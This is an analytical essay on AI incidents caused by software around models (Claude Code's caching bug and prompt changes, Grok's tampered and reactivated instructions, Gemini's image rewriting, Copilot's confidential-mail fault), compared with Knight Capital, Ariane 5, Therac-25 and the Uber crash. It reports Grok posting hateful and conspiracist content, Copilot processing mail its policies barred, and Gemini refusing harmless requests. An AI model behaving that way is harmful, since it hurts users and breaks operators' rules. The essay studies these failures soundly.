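Unlike bugs in training code, faults in the system prompt, the harness or the retrieval component do not change the model's weights, so engineers can usually fix them quickly once they know the cause. Finding the cause can take much longer. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, complained for about six weeks before the company published a full explanation.

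### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands, often in a long series of steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces complaints about the tool's quality to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Live | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable work |
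| Clearing old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts | Reasoning lost on every later turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | 3% drop on one evaluation |

People who used the same models through Anthropic's API, with their own software, were unaffected. The changes reached different Claude Code users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

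The first change was a deliberate trade-off. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the program. Anthropic added reminders that users could change the setting, but most kept the new default. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had not known about the change and had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". The software did what its engineers intended, but Avižienis and colleagues would still count the decision as a fault, of the kind that people recognise only afterwards.

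The third change was a line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A plausible reason is that a model uses the text between tool calls to plan its next step.

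A drop of this size could easily be chance. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, and a company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a score fall by chance. Finding the drop in two models makes chance less likely, and removing the line had little downside, so reverting it was sensible even on moderate evidence.

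### The caching bug, turn by turn

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit remain available on later turns. The harness sends the whole conversation again with every request. Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid processing it each time, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore pays for the whole conversation to be processed again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by removing old reasoning once, on the first request after a break of more than an hour.

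The code removed it on every request for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a shop's checkout page and takes a long lunch after the second turn. The letters in the table stand for the reasoning the model wrote on each turn, A on turn 1, B on turn 2 and so on. (The table assumes one block of reasoning per turn, and that blocks stay out once the software has cleared them.)

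| Request | Reasoning sent, as intended | Reasoning sent, with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | none | none |
| Turn 2 | A | A |
| Turn 3, after lunch | B | B |
| Turn 4 | B, C | C |
| Turn 5 | B, C, D | D |
| Turn 6 | B, C, D, E | E |

In B, for example, the model might have worked out that it must not delete an old function because the shop's accounting program still uses it. On turn 4 that reasoning is gone. The model can still see its earlier edits, but not why it left the function alone, so it may now delete the function. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness treated the message as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning from the current task.

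The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits. A cache helps only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same, and dropping a block changes everything after it. If a session has 100,000 tokens after the break and each turn adds 2,000, ten requests need about 118,000 tokens of fresh processing with a working cache. If the cache never helps, they need 1,090,000, about nine times as many. This is the worst case, because part of the conversation may still match and cached text is not free either, but it shows how a change meant to save money could raise costs.

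### Why reviews, tests and staff missed it

According to Anthropic, the change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by its own staff. The tests may have missed the fault partly because, as the table shows, the correct and faulty versions send the same reasoning on the first request after the break. To reveal a difference, a test would have had to simulate an hour of inactivity and then continue for at least one more turn.

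Reviewers had a different problem. The bug arose from the way three components worked together: the code in Claude Code that manages the conversation, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. Someone who read only the changed lines could have found them reasonable. (Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the related code as well.)

Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, affected how messages queued on Anthropic's servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which inadvertently suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Many staff were also using a version with unreleased features. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

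Old, idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", may not be rare among heavy users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. He is one unusually active user, but Anthropic could have checked its own usage data before deciding how thoroughly to test them.

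### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users of the social network X who mention it in a post. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

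xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. As Gizmodo reports, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and promised new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub. It did not disclose what happened to the staff involved.

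If this explanation is correct, the software and the model both followed the new prompt, and the fault was in a release process that let somebody change the bot's public answers without a second person's approval. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so the company already had a reason to protect the prompt better.

### Sixteen hours in July

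On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about users. In *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The code update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later.

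The update accidentally appended a set of deprecated instructions, which engineers had not deleted, to Grok's input. (Dormant code was also reactivated at the trading firm Knight Capital, discussed in a later section.) xAI identified three harmful lines by removing and testing parts of the text. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a thread full of extremist posts was effectively an instruction to sound like an extremist. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

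xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple", and that nobody had changed the model's weights, training data or fine-tuning, according to Jewish Insider. xAI also said that none of its other services using Grok models were affected. If so, the same weights behaved normally without the old instructions, and the incident would not have happened if the surrounding software had worked as specified. By that standard it was a conventional fault.

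But Grok still wrote the posts, and the lawmakers had asked why people should not conclude that they reflected patterns in its training data and weights. The three lines contain no reference to Jews or Hitler, so the content had to come from the threads, from what the model had learned, or from both. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a tendency of the model. xAI could have tested how much the weights contributed by giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If those models had refused to join in, Grok's training would be partly to blame. xAI did not report such a comparison in its statement.

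Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, thought a change in training was a likelier explanation than a system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a developer should prevent hate speech in training, or at least run a second model to detect it. He compared relying on a single prompt to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Messing spoke before xAI published its account and was commenting on a different line in the prompt, so his doubts about the cause deserve less weight than his point about missing safeguards.

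By 6 July, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that line on 8 July, the day it switched off the bot. This complicates xAI's explanation, because outsiders can't separate the effect of the deliberate line from that of the accidental ones. xAI's own experiments might have separated them, but it published only the conclusions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt again told Grok not to shy away from such claims but now required empirical evidence.

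Tests by the New York Times suggest that both the prompt and the weights affect Grok's answers. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, mostly about government and the economy. On abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. A few sentences in a prompt can change a model's answers a great deal on some subjects and hardly at all on others, presumably because of its training.

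Someone at xAI originally wrote the retired instructions for public use, and the coding error explains only why they returned. The Guardian's *AI chatbot 'MechaHitler' could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025) reports that Nicolas Suzor, a law professor who testified for Australia's online safety regulator in a case involving X, said human influence on AI goes "all the way down". X's own expert witness, the economist Chris Berg, argued that only the user's intent matters because a language model has no intent. Berg's argument is weak here because many users had not asked for hateful content, and it overlooks the people who wrote the instructions.

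A conventional fault probably set off the incident, and a model with stronger learned resistance would probably have limited it. xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" accurately describes what changed on 7 July, but not everything that made the posts possible.

### Hidden changes to a user's request

An operator can also change the user's text before it reaches a model. This is useful for image generators, because people tend to type short requests and a longer description often gives a better picture. A program or a language model expands the request without the user seeing it.

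In February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. The images came from a separate model, Imagen 2 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Users soon noticed racially diverse people in historical scenes where they made no sense, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

Hidden rewriting can produce exactly this kind of mistake. Suppose a rule adds "of various ethnic backgrounds" to every request for a picture of people:

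- "Someone walking a dog" becomes "someone walking a dog, of various ethnic backgrounds". Over several pictures, the user sees a range of people, which is reasonable.
- "A king of England in 1300" becomes "a king of England in 1300, of various ethnic backgrounds". The image model follows the description correctly, and the picture is historically wrong.

When a rule rewrites a request before it reaches the image model, the user sees only the original request and the picture, so the model appears to be at fault. An engineer could fix such a rule in minutes, for instance by making it skip requests that name a historical period or a particular group. The repair would be much harder if the model had learned the same behavior from its training data.

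It is uncertain whether a rewriting rule, a system prompt or extra training caused Gemini's image errors. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan acknowledged that some images were inaccurate or offensive. He blamed efforts to show a range of people, which "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. That explanation fits all three causes equally well. Raghavan also said that the model had become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests, which seems more like learned behaviour. The case therefore illustrates well how hidden rewriting could fail, but it is weak evidence that rewriting caused these errors.

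### Retrieval and access control

A retrieval component can return too much, including material that the model should never receive. In early 2026, for example, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot led the assistant to summarise emails labelled confidential.

An assistant for office mail, such as Microsoft's Copilot, must check separately whether the user is allowed to read a message and whether the assistant is allowed to process it. A company can forbid the processing with a data loss prevention policy, a set of rules about where sensitive information may go. Microsoft's statement that nobody saw anything they were not authorised to see means that the first check worked. The second failed in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but not in inboxes. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that sent messages presumably included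 whole threads, with the incoming mail quoted below. Copilot may therefore have had access to a confidential message through the reply to it, even though it could not use the original in the inbox.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) argues that Microsoft's reassurance misses the purpose of the labels. The objection is fair because a law firm may not want any AI system to process a client's messages, whoever is asking. But the article also claims that Copilot gave summaries to "anyone who asked", which is an overstatement if the first check worked. The evidence suggests that Copilot breached companies' instructions, but there is no known leak to outsiders.

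Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory, as quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, is dated 3 February. Microsoft could have tested for it fairly easily. An engineer could put a labelled email that defines an invented word in every folder, then ask Copilot what the word means. If Copilot gives the definition, the check has failed. Answers to open questions can rarely be checked this simply, but access rules can, because there is a definite list of what the model may receive.

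Retrieval can also supply material that is unrestricted but unreliable. Shortly after the July incident, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname, because it doesn't have one. The search returned viral posts about "MechaHitler" that the July incident had prompted, and Grok 4 gave that as its name. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, reproduces the company's explanation and the new prompt, which instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

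Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. xAI changed the prompt here too, but said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). The search tool worked correctly in both cases, and the search terms came from the model. The surname problem is perhaps best described as a missing rule about sources, while the searches for Musk's views look mostly like learned behaviour that xAI temporarily corrected through the prompt.

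### Filters that block too much or too little

An output filter can fail by blocking harmless text as well as by letting harmful text through. In late 2024, a filter stopped ChatGPT from writing the name David Mayer. More training would have been the wrong fix, because the model itself was able to write the name.

In July 2025, while Grok was posting hateful replies on X, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", Engadget reports. This suggests that Grok previously had no such filter, or one that was too weak. A filter would not have removed the faulty instructions, but even an imperfect one could have reduced the harm. For example, a filter that caught 95% of hateful replies would have let through only 50 out of 1,000. It would also have produced a sudden rise in blocked replies, which could have alerted engineers overnight.

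Stricter filters block more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. Suppose a bot writes a million replies a day, of which 100 are hateful, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the acceptable ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless replies a day to catch at most 100 hateful ones. That trade-off may be acceptable, but when users complain about refusals, engineers need a record of which component blocked the answer. Raghavan described Gemini as too cautious but did not make clear whether a filter or the model itself was refusing.

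### How far to trust a company's own account

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own failures. They know the most about what happened, but they choose what to disclose. A coding error is often the most comfortable explanation for a company, because the company can say that it has fixed the problem and that its model and intentions were sound.

A blanket distrust would also be a mistake. OpenAI blamed its choice of rewards for the goblins, and its training for GPT-4o's flattery, so companies do not always blame code. How much an explanation proves depends on how likely the company would have been to give it if it were false. Let p be the probability, before the company has spoken, that a conventional fault was responsible. Let a be the chance that the company blames such a fault when it is the real cause, and b the chance that it does so when it is not. After the company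 has blamed a conventional fault, the probability becomes

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bug caused an incident (p), a 95% chance of being told so if it did (a), and a 50% chance of being told so if it didn't (b). A bare statement that it was a bug then raises the probability only a little, to about 66%. If the explanation contains details that outsiders could easily disprove, b might be only 5%, which would raise the probability to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show why detail matters more than an apology.

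By this measure, Anthropic's account is fairly strong. It includes dates, version numbers, the prompt's text and the setting that caused the caching bug. Claude Code's users can also inspect some of what the program does on their computers. Anthropic also admits to a bad decision and an embarrassing testing failure.

Anthropic's earlier statements were much less complete. In early April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered a detailed complaint on Hacker News under the username bcherny. He discussed the effort setting and a change that hid the model's reasoning from the screen, but not the caching bug, which was then live. He may not have known about the bug yet, but that is a weaker excuse for Anthropic's later reply to Axios. The company fixed the bug on 10 April, but when Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on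 16 April, it pointed to a 6 March post about the effort setting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some customers felt "gaslit".

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly made the product worse to save money. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had "specific technical causes". Both can be true, since the caching change was meant to reduce processing and the bug is the same whatever the motive. Anthropic gives the motive as shorter waits in its summary and as lower costs for users in its detailed explanation. It also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. The effort change is consistent with that only if "models" means the weights, since the company knew that the new default would give slightly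 worse results.

The three changes may not explain all the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. The complaint that Cherny answered put the drop in Claude's reasoning depth at about 67% by late February, before the first of the three changes. Cherny objected that stored sessions no longer contained the reasoning, which could distort such an analysis. This is a good objection to the measurements of reasoning, but not to the counts of tool calls. He also said that since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, a change that Anthropic's April account omits.

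Other outside evidence is weaker. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The team tracked defects, security problems and how often Claude completed its tasks, but the article does not explain how the team combined these into one figure. The 47% does not contradict Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the prompt change on one evaluation. Anthropic gives no numbers for the other two changes, so nobody outside the company knows how large the whole decline was. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50%, so these tests show almost no decline.

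According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found instructions to be brief, such as "short and concise", still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had reverted a change that added length limits. These phrases are different from the limits Anthropic removed, so they don't suggest that it lied about the revert, but they do suggest that other wording may also reduce quality.

xAI's account of July is detailed about the instructions and precise about the times, but it has not published the code or the results of its experiments. The company also had a strong interest in separating the incident from its model, since Musk announced a new version of Grok the next day. After May, xAI had promised more checks on changes to the prompt. Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asks which checks it had actually introduced. The July update came through other code,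 so a review of the prompt file alone might have missed it. Even on xAI's own explanations, the company lost control of Grok's instructions three times in six months, which is stronger evidence of a weak process than any single account is of a particular bug.

Companies also decide which failures to explain. Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users made its diagnosis possible. If the caching bug had affected a rarely used feature, or made answers worse in a way that was hard to notice, users might not have complained and Anthropic might not have written a postmortem.

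## Official investigations of reused code and broken assumptions

Official investigators can demand records, take testimony under oath and describe failings that a company would rather keep quiet. For example, after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the employee in the driver's seat said that her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been attending to the car's control tablet. But a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme for the whole drive, and the tablet had logged no input from her around the time of the crash.

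Only one of the four cases below, Tempe, involves a learned model. The others involve a trading firm, a rocket and a radiotherapy machine. Their faults were conventional, and investigators could trace them almost step by step.

These accounts have weaknesses too. Knight Capital, the trading firm, settled with its regulator without admitting or denying the findings. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed the board that investigated their own rocket, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). No official body investigated the radiotherapy accidents as a whole, so the best account comes from two researchers who compiled it from lawsuits and government files.

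### A forgotten function at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market.

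The fault began with Power Peg, a router function that Knight stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter of the shares already traded to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier part of the program. Power Peg would no longer have stopped when an order was complete, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no mark on an order. "Yes" had meant "use Power Peg" and now meant "use the new code", which was safe only if every server had the new code.

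| When | What happened | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight retires Power Peg but leaves it on the servers | Deleting it |
| 2005 | Engineers move the counter without retesting Power Peg | A test showing that Power Peg no longer stopped |
| July 2012 | Programmers reuse Power Peg's flag | A new flag, which the old code would have ignored |
| From 27 July | A technician misses one of the eight servers | A second person checking the installation |
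| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alarm that someone has to investigate |
| After the market opens at 9:30 | The eighth server sends orders without end | A comparison of outgoing with incoming orders, or an enforced limit on the firm's total position |
| During the 45 minutes | Engineers remove the new code from the seven correct servers | An instruction to disconnect the router first |

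The router made 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others.

Knight's new code had gone onto a few servers at a time, unlike the CrowdStrike update covered in the next section. A staged rollout normally reveals a fault while its effects are still limited, but this one revealed nothing, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

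Knight's rollback made the problem worse because it restored the old code on seven more servers while incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Rolling back a program is safe only if the earlier version can handle the input it will now receive.

An enforced limit would probably have been the strongest safeguard, because it would have worked even if nobody remembered Power Peg. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but no software blocked orders that exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, and even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. The emails were a weaker safeguard, because staff would have had to recognise the name of a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, and the word "disabled" sounds reassuring.

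Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added checks against that mistake but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 incident, less than 3% of what the firm lost on the faulty orders.

### Ariane 5 and a number that did not fit

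On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and produced a value that depended on horizontal speed. The program calculated this value as a 64-bit number, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the value had peaked at 10,000 on the old rocket (an invented figure), it would have risen toward 50,000 on the new one, past the 16-bit limit.

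The failure took only a few seconds:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large for the backup unit, which shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
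5. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment function served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption. They had done this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

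The engineers had considered the danger of a number that was too large. An analysis had found seven variables at risk, and they added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the value that depended on horizontal speed, that reasoning held only for Ariane 4. The code did not include the reason, and there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

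Tests could have exposed the error, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test the unit under those flight conditions. Engineers also simulated complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real unit. The board considered their reasons for this technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that success on Ariane 4 had proved the unit fit for Ariane 5.

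The backup was useless because it ran the same software. If two units each fail at random in one flight out of 1,000, both fail in only one flight out of a million. But if a design error makes one unit fail, an identical unit with the same input will fail too. Ariane's engineers had planned mainly for random hardware failures, so the specification required a unit to shut down after any error. The board would have preferred the unit to keep sending its best estimate.

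The board's evidence is unusually strong. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the units' memory contained details of the failure. When engineers ran the software with data from the flight, it failed the same way.

### Software in place of hardware in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. For *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) drew on lawsuits, sworn statements and documents from regulators. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software, and they learned almost nothing about the one programmer who wrote it.

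The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam with about 100 times as much current, because a filter absorbs much of the energy. A turntable moved the correct equipment into place for each treatment. The basic danger was that the machine would fire the high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of the interlocks with software checks and reused routines from older machines. The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the same software bugs. Create Digital, an engineering magazine, reports that the bug only blew a fuse on that model. Because the hardware had made the bug harmless, years of safe use were little evidence that the software was safe on its own.

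The best-documented accident happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, describes it in detail. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and confirmed the other settings. If an operator made this change within the eight seconds the machine took to set itself up, the turntable could end up in the wrong position. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

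The display showed a dose far below the prescribed one because the intense beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often stopped for minor reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into use, and it overdosed another patient on 11 April. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, did much of the work that led to an explanation.

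AECL's confidence came partly from a 1983 safety analysis that left out programming errors. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. Experience could not have supported that number. If a machine has worked n times without a certain failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, so 30,000 safe treatments would support a rate below about one in 10,000. Supporting a rate of four in a billion per treatment would take about 750 million safe treatments, and people would have to keep using the machine in the same way. At Tyler, use had changed because the operator had become faster with practice, which made a correction within eight seconds more likely.

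Leveson and Turner argue against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a coding error alone. They believe that complex software will always have another bug, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage. They write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". The case supports them fairly well, because the Therac-20 shared a bug with the Therac-25 but injured nobody. Fixing one bug at a time also failed to prevent further overdoses. AECL knew about a software problem by April 1986, but the last overdose happened nine months later in Yakima, Washington. The later redesign added hardware safeguards.

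### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

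| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown | Changes between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
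| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing classifications were perception errors, and the software never recognised a pedestrian. They were presumably learned behaviour, since the NTSB says that automated driving relies on machine learning, though it does not describe this part of the software. Engineers had deliberately written the other rules that contributed to the crash:

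- Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. Each time, the woman became a new object with no history of moving across the road.
- The software did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might intend to do. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.
- If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited for one second without alerting the driver. Uber wanted to prevent dangerous braking for false alarms.
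- If the software could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.
- Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands.

A rough calculation suggests that the lost tracking history mattered more than the one-second wait. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. If the software had identified her path and started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, when the sensors had already been tracking her for three seconds,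 the car could have stopped about 6 metres short of her, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

Uber later changed the software to keep the history of reclassified objects, remove the one-second wait and allow for people crossing anywhere. In its simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. But Uber tested all the changes together and had also continued to develop the software, so the result does not show how much any one change helped.

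In a simulation by Volvo, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. So the death could probably have been prevented without a better perception model. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so both systems could run at once.

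The driver, who was the last safeguard, spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, including five of the last six seconds. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away, while the car first detected the woman from about 350 feet. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

Uber's management had made driver inattention more likely and harder to notice. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The company also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained drivers for this, and they regularly met such pedestrians, but its software did not properly account for them.

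The NTSB gives the driver's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety management, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It does not assign legal blame. The car logged no system failures, and the engineered rules worked as designed. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the faults in those rules were in the specification. The inconsistent classification was a separate failure. Correcting either the rules or the classification might have saved the woman's life.

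### Assumptions that stopped being true

In each case, a safe design depended on something that later changed.

| Case | Assumption | Why it had seemed safe | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Nobody will activate Power Peg | Knight had stopped using it | New code reused its flag |
| Ariane 5 | The value will fit into 16 bits | Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed slowly | Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast |
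| Therac-25 | A software error cannot release a dangerous beam | Hardware prevented this on the Therac-20 | AECL removed much of that hardware |
| Tempe | A person will brake in an emergency | Two people used to share the work | Uber left one person in the car |

Knight Capital is the clearest case of an unrecorded assumption, because there is no sign that anyone wrote down what had to be true for the old code to be harmless. The same may apply to the Therac-25, for which AECL kept little documentation. Recording an assumption helps only if somebody checks it again when the setting changes. Ariane's engineers had analysed their assumption and agreed on it, but the reasoning was hard to find. Uber's design explicitly relied on the driver, and having two people in the car would not have guaranteed that either was watching.

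Four famous accidents cannot show how common this mechanism is, because investigators can nearly always find a false assumption after an accident, while assumptions that hold attract no attention. In Liu and colleagues' collection of bugs in inference engines, incompatible hardware and versions made up 22% of the causes, which gives a rough idea of the frequency in AI software. These bugs arose in settings the software did not support, but many would have caused an obvious crash during installation.

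The same mechanism also applies to the ordinary code around a model. Google engineers copied one page's filter for removing old posts to another page, where a post's age mattered less. Kimi K2's template relied on an option that vLLM did not pass on, and xAI's code brought back instructions for Grok that engineers had retired but not deleted. In each case, engineers could have stated the assumption in one sentence and tested it.

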